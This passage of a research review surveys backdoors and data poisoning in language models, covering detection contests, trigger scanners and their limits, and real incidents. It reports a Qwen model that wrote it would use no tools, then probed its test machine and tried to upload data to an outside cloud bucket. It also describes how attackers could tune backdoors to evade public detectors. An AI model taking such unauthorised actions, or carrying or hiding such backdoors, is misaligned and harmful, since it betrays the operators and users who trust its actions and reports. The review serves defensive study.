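TrojAI's evidence on language models is thin. The first round, in April 2024, had only 12 secret models. If half of them were poisoned, a detector that guessed at random would have had about a one in five chance of scoring 0.67 or better. The October 2024 round had 136 secret models, but entrants had only 11 models to learn from.

The first round was also too easy in one respect. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", which the poisoned model had seen so often in fine-tuning that it supplied the last two words when given the first. For the next round, the testers planted a less mechanical behaviour, in which the model answered the question properly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product.

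Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem. The models have too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Removing a backdoor proved difficult too. The programme scored attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of general ability kept

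The best result on a leaderboard for 21 language models was 0.52, the score for a method that removes 60% of the attack's success and keeps 87% of the model's ability. An entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. A user who applies such a method without knowing whether the model is poisoned may damage a clean model.

### A competition to find the trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier contest in which entrants tried to find the triggers in five Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters. Each trigger made its model comply with harmful requests. The test was blind in that the organisers, not the contestants, had planted the backdoors. But the contestants knew that all five models were poisoned, what the backdoors did, and that each trigger was 5 to 15 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers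 of five tokens alone.

Twelve teams entered the competition. One team found one trigger exactly and a second except for its final exclamation mark, helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English. The two best teams compared the five models and looked for tokens whose internal representations had changed by an unusual amount. This worked because all five had started from the same model and had different triggers. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have such a set of models. They had also made the backdoors strong by poisoning 25% of the training data, five times as much as the attack needed.

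For one model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but worked better. A search can therefore find a string that makes a model misbehave without finding the backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

TrojAI's testers treated a model's habit of completing its own trigger as a flaw in the test. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner on the same habit:

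1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A model that has memorised its fine-tuning data often reproduces some of it, including poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the string while processing the question, its choice of words becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one.
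4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when given the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Two rival detectors did worse than the scanner on the hostile-sentence models, and worse than their developers had claimed.

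The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two. All 41 models with the hostile sentence had the same trigger, so the test provides a lot of evidence about different models and training methods but little about different triggers. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for that task were poisoned. A model will memorise those far more readily than a few hundred poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining set, and the study did not test the scanner on a backdoor of that kind.

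The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the search for candidates but less true of the last step. The researchers used a tool that looks for security flaws to recognise the insecure code, and they weighted the three signs differently for the two behaviours. Somebody scanning an unknown model would have to guess which kinds of harm to check for.

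### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of backdoors. They made about 800 poisoned models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering in a hostile tone, and disparaging one famous person. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

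The simplest method worked best. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on each model, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures don't count against the method, because the model had barely learned the backdoor.

However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A real defender could find a one-token trigger by trying every token in the vocabulary, but could not try every phrase. The methods that searched without a list, by adjusting a string step by step to make the model misbehave, never found the trigger. They produced general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different approach, which uses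 reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

Jailbreaks also caused false alarms in the simple ranking. In one model, half of the random tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In another, 97% of the random tokens changed an "unsafe" label to "safe", so the trigger's first place in that ranking was not evidence of a backdoor.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's refusal behaviour on a given input depended on its weights. Planted triggers usually weakened this dependence, while most jailbreaks did not. A cut-off on this measure removed most false alarms and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its methods and 0.80 in its results, so the cut-off needs testing on new models before anyone relies on it.

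Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods. The score shifted by up to 10% in some poisoned models, but they measured that shift against a clean model trained in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

### Triggers that are ideas

Most of these methods look for a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether the first step of Microsoft's scanner would help with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the poisoned model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The complete scanner, which samples in many more ways, was not tested, but these samples gave its later steps very little to use.

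Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor that responds to more than its exact trigger can also help the defender, because a scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often work, and in their smallest model a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off a backdoor. In ToxScreen, a backdoor trained on phrases for Joe Biden responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model not to respond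 to inexact triggers.

### Detecting a backdoor of unknown design

In TrojAI and the 2024 competition, the people looking for the backdoors had not planted them. Microsoft's researchers and the ToxScreen team did nearly all the planting and searching themselves, which makes it easier to choose settings that suit those backdoors, even unintentionally. None of these tests included an attacker who was trying to defeat the particular detector being used.

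The design of the trigger can greatly affect how well detectors work. While preparing the round on Android apps, TrojAI's testers tried existing detectors so they could make the round difficult. The best detector scored 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one method of choosing the trigger. An attacker can run the same kind of check, since many detectors are public.

Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training the poisoned models to behave exactly like the originals on clean inputs. The backdoor for the hostile tone still worked in most of the smaller models after this training, but the one for harmful requests mostly failed, and the training ruined the models with 8 billion parameters. They measured whether the backdoors still worked but did not test whether detectors missed them. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that, for some simple networks, a supplier can hide a backdoor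 from every efficient test.

Backdoored models are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If 100 models in a repository of 100,000 are poisoned, it flags 90 of them along with 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is correct. Trigger reconstruction helps here because it gives the investigator a specific input to try on each flagged model.

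## What has been seen in deployed systems

No publicly known case shows that poisoning a large language model has harmed real users. Showing this would require evidence that somebody attempted it, that the poisoned data entered training, that it changed the model, and that harm followed.

| Case | Somebody tried | Poison entered training | Model changed | Harm followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot, 2016 | Yes | Probably | Probably | Abusive public posts |
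| Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes | Probably | Not shown | Not shown |
| Jailbreak text and DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Yes | Plausible | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pravda network | False articles published, purpose disputed | Plausible | Not shown | Chatbots repeated false claims, at least partly through web search |
| Poison Fountain and similar tools, 2026 | Yes | One page found in a public dataset | Not shown | Not shown |
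| Fake Qwen2 file, 2026 | Yes | No training involved | No real model in the file | Unknown |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 2026 | Not shown | Not shown | Cause of the behaviour unknown | No, the upload was blocked |

### Systems that learned from their users

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Vassilev and colleagues count this as poisoning because Tay kept learning from its conversations. But some of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, which requires no learning, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from training.

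The Gmail case is better evidence that people who stand to gain from poisoning a deployed classifier have tried to do it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts over the previous winter to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. These attempts don't show whether the filter got worse.

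Unlike Tay and Gmail's filter, a language model usually learns from a fixed collection of data, and its developer tests the trained model before release. An attack like the one on Tay would therefore take months to have any effect and would have to get past more checks.

### Text planted for language models

Banerjee and Aarne cite "Basilisk Venom", a case named by Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0din, as an attack already in the wild. Somebody had put jailbreak instructions in public code repositories, and months later DeepSeek R1 seemed unusually willing to follow them. Developers collect such repositories for training, so the instructions may well have been in R1's training data.

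It's much less certain that the text caused the behaviour. R1 was easy to jailbreak anyway. Researchers at Cisco reported in early 2025 that it complied with all 50 harmful prompts they tried. A fair test would compare the planted wording with new jailbreaks of the same kind that had never been online. R1's weights are public, so anyone could run this test on a machine without internet access, to rule out the model having looked the text up.

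The same question applies to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. INSS treats the network as a state-level case of poisoning. However, several of the chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, and a chatbot that links to an article most likely read it while answering rather than during training.

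Alyukov and colleagues got much lower figures later that year, in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. About 5% of the answers they collected repeated the false claims, and about 8% referred to the network's sites. This happened mostly on subjects that few reliable sources had covered, which suggests the sites were filling gaps in search results. If so, removing them from the results would end the effect. These studies don't rule out that models also learned some of the claims in training. To find out, researchers could switch off web search and compare models trained before and after a claim first appeared.

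The people behind Poison Fountain and the tarpits openly want to spoil training data. Zhang and colleagues found one tarpit page in a public pretraining dataset, but nobody has shown that such text has made a model worse. Any damage would also be hard to trace. A model that makes slightly more coding errors than expected might have been trained on poisoned code or on ordinary bad code, which is common on the web.

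### A fake model on a sharing site

One attack from 2026 was clearly malicious but did not involve training. halaali198 reports in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* that somebody uploaded a supposed copy of Alibaba's Qwen2 on 27 March. The file contained code to give the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads when halaali198 reported it three days later, and Hugging Face then removed it.

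The file was about 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model. It was ordinary malware with a model's name on it, and malware scanners can look for such files. The case shows that criminals already use model-sharing sites and that some people download from accounts they know nothing about. A working model that had been tampered with could spread the same way. The download count doesn't measure how many people ran the file, and some of the downloads may have come from automated scanners.

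### The Qwen upload

The most disputed case began on 26 October 2026, when the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an Alibaba model had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the model as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen4 design released in August. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* is aimed at companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and assume that this prevents their data from leaving those servers.

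Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. In one task, the model had to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a script with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs it. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and read the network settings. It also tried to upload a short test string to a storage bucket on Alibaba's cloud service and checked whether the upload had worked. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

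Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload didn't include the list of files or the network settings. Even if the upload had succeeded, the recipient would have learned very little.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, which is still enough to matter at scale. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports Cohere's estimate of up to 100 attempts a week on a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week. Cohere didn't know whether the behaviour was intended or an accident of training. Alibaba had not commented when the first reports came out.

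Many developers at first suspected a backdoor, while many others thought the concern was overblown. Some sceptics argued that a model writing a rule about curl might run a curl command to see what it does, as a human analyst would. Franzen replies that the task asked only for a rule, and that uploading a file to an outside server isn't the behaviour the rule was meant to detect. Critics also pointed out that Cohere sells rival models. Cohere had published no equivalent results for its own models or anyone else's, so nobody could tell whether Qwen was unusual.

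It is also unclear whether anyone was waiting for the upload. When Franzen contacted the same address afterwards, the service replied that the bucket did not exist. It may have existed during Cohere's test, but Cohere has not established who controlled it, if anyone did. Repeatedly sending files to an unclaimed address could still be dangerous, because a criminal who knew the bucket's name could presumably register it.

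### Cohere's and Check Point's follow-up tests

To find out what had triggered the upload, Cohere had the model complete the beginning of a command hundreds of times. Constantin reports that 23–36% of these completions contained the internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys, which Cohere interpreted as an attempt to steal credentials. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share containing a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

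These figures are less alarming than they look, because a command to save a download needs an address to download from and almost any competent model would supply one. If both pairs of figures are shares of all completions, a watchlist host appeared in about one in eight of the completions with an address before the change and one in four after it. That is a twofold rise, compared with the 46-fold rise in the headline figures. The tests also did not measure how often the model would start such a command by itself.

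Cohere released its test records so that others could check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), one early sceptic reviewed them and found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately hiding its intent.

Three days after Cohere's announcement, the security company Check Point published its own experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, each time giving the model the recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and letting it fill in the rest. According to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026), the model produced 52 different hosts, some of which were invalid or seemed to be on the local network.

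The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of replays. A backdoor built to send stolen files to one server should name that server much more reliably, since the attacker would lose files sent anywhere else. Check Point also edited an earlier step in the record, where the model checked which tools were installed, by swapping the order of curl and wget. This changed how often the model went on to write a curl network command. Such sensitivity to a trivial detail looks more like a model continuing a familiar pattern than carrying out a plan.

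But every replay began after the model had started using a tool, which Check Point acknowledges and Wes considers the main limit of the experiment. The replays show that the model largely improvised the destination, but not why it started an upload when it had been asked for a detection rule.

### Why it is hard to tell a backdoor from an error

The behaviour could have an innocent explanation. Developers train agents in simulated computers, often on their own cloud service, and an agent that uploads thousands of files to Alibaba storage during training may occasionally do it again in a similar situation. Cohere mentioned leftover data from training environments as a possible cause, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang said Cohere's own models had picked up strange habits in training. Alibaba's ROME agent had earlier opened a connection out of its training environment, and apparently nobody had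 planted that behaviour.

The rarity of Qwen's upload doesn't rule out that the behavior was planted. Lai and colleagues deliberately trained models to contact an outside server, and before reinforcement learning those models did so on at most 0.2% of prompts. A backdoor whose trigger appears in one call in 100,000 would produce the same overall rate as an error that occurs at random once in 100,000 calls.

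When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. This is evidence against a backdoor that responds to the prompt every time, but very weak evidence against behaviour that is rare even on that prompt. If the chance on each run were 1 in 100,000, it would take about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. However, Cohere's rate is an average over many kinds of task, and the rate on tasks that involve curl could be much higher.

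Other details can also be read either way. The model's action contradicted its reasoning, which could be a sign of concealment, but a model's written reasoning often doesn't predict what it does next. A harmless test string would be worthless to an attacker trying to steal data, though a careful one might send it first to check that the route works. Because the connection was blocked, nobody knows what the model would have done after a successful upload.

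Outsiders could narrow down the possible explanations by rerunning the original task from the beginning many thousands of times and changing one element at a time, such as the mention of curl. They could also give the same task to comparable models from other developers. If those models sometimes uploaded files to their own makers' cloud services, a backdoor would be a much less likely explanation. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer quoted by Franzen, made a similar point by asking whether a Cohere model that referred to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion.

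The most direct evidence would be the training data, which only Alibaba has. A search of it might find thousands of ordinary training tasks that include uploads, which would settle the matter for most people, but Alibaba would have to let someone independent do the search. Willison (2025) had made the related point that when the training data of a model that writes software is secret, nobody can conclusively rule out that the model would add backdoors to its code, even if its weights are public.

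Companies that use the model don't need to wait for this. Wes concludes that the evidence supports the claim that the model acted unsafely but does not prove that it has a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model either way. An agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to upload files, so its owner can block uploads.

### What finding nothing can tell us

Anyone can look for backdoors by running a detector on models from a public repository, without waiting for a suspicious incident. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the more models it covered and the larger the share of backdoors its detector can catch.

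Suppose a share p of all models is poisoned and a detector catches a share s of the poisoned ones. A model picked at random then gives a hit with probability p × s, and the chance of no hits in n models is

(1 − ps)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when n × p × s is about 3. So after a search with no hits, we can say with 95% confidence only that

p < 3 / (n × s), approximately.

With 1,000 models and a detector that catches half of all backdoors, up to 0.6% of models could still be poisoned. If the detector catches one backdoor in 20, up to 6% could be.

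| Detector catches | 100 models checked | 1,000 models checked | 10,000 models checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of backdoors | 3.3% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
| 50% of backdoors | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 5% of backdoors | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |

In a repository of 100,000 models, an upper limit of 0.6% means up to 600 poisoned models and one of 6% means up to 6,000, though the real number could be zero.

The value of s is the weak point, because it comes from tests on backdoors that researchers made themselves. If an attacker keeps only a backdoor that the public detectors miss, s falls towards zero, and a search provides almost no evidence about such backdoors, however many models it covers.

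The formula also assumes that the searchers judged every alarm correctly. This is difficult because models can develop weaknesses that resemble planted ones without any tampering, as Reese and colleagues found. The same strange trigger in several models would stand out, so a search is better at ruling out a coordinated campaign than a single tampered model.

For the handful of models that most people use, what matters is whether each one is clean, not what share of the models in a repository are poisoned. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a popular model has a backdoor at 1%, and a detector then finds nothing. That estimate falls to about 0.5% if the detector catches half of such backdoors, but only to 0.95% if it catches one in 20.

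The same caution applies to Chinese models, which US officials want to restrict partly because of possible backdoors. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) repeats a finding by the news site Rest of World in August that nobody had publicly documented such a backdoor. This is a fair objection to claims that backdoors have already been found, but it is weaker evidence that none exist, since we don't know how many people have looked or what tools they used.

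### Who could know about a case and not report it

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely mostly on news reports and other published accounts, so they omit cases that nobody has published. Tay drew attention because its abusive posts were public. A backdoor that made an agent leak one company's files would look like an ordinary break-in, and investigators might never examine the model.

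Legal duties to report incidents mostly depend on harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined by outcomes such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised changes to a model's weights count only if they lead to death or injury. A developer that found a dormant backdoor and removed it before release would probably not have to report it under either law.

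The developer would also have reasons to stay quiet. An announcement could frighten customers, lead to lawsuits and reveal to the attacker which check had worked. Data contractors risk losing clients if they admit a worker tampered with the data, and security firms often promise their clients confidentiality. An intelligence agency that found a foreign backdoor might prefer to watch how the attacker used it.

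Public cases tend to come from people who have something to gain by publishing, or at least nothing to lose. An independent researcher reported the fake Qwen2 file. Cohere, which announced the Qwen upload, competes with Alibaba for customers, as Franzen and Reuters both note. Cohere's commercial interest doesn't make its account wrong, and it released its records for others to check. But because of such interests, the public record probably overrepresents faults that companies found in rivals' models relative to those they found in their own.
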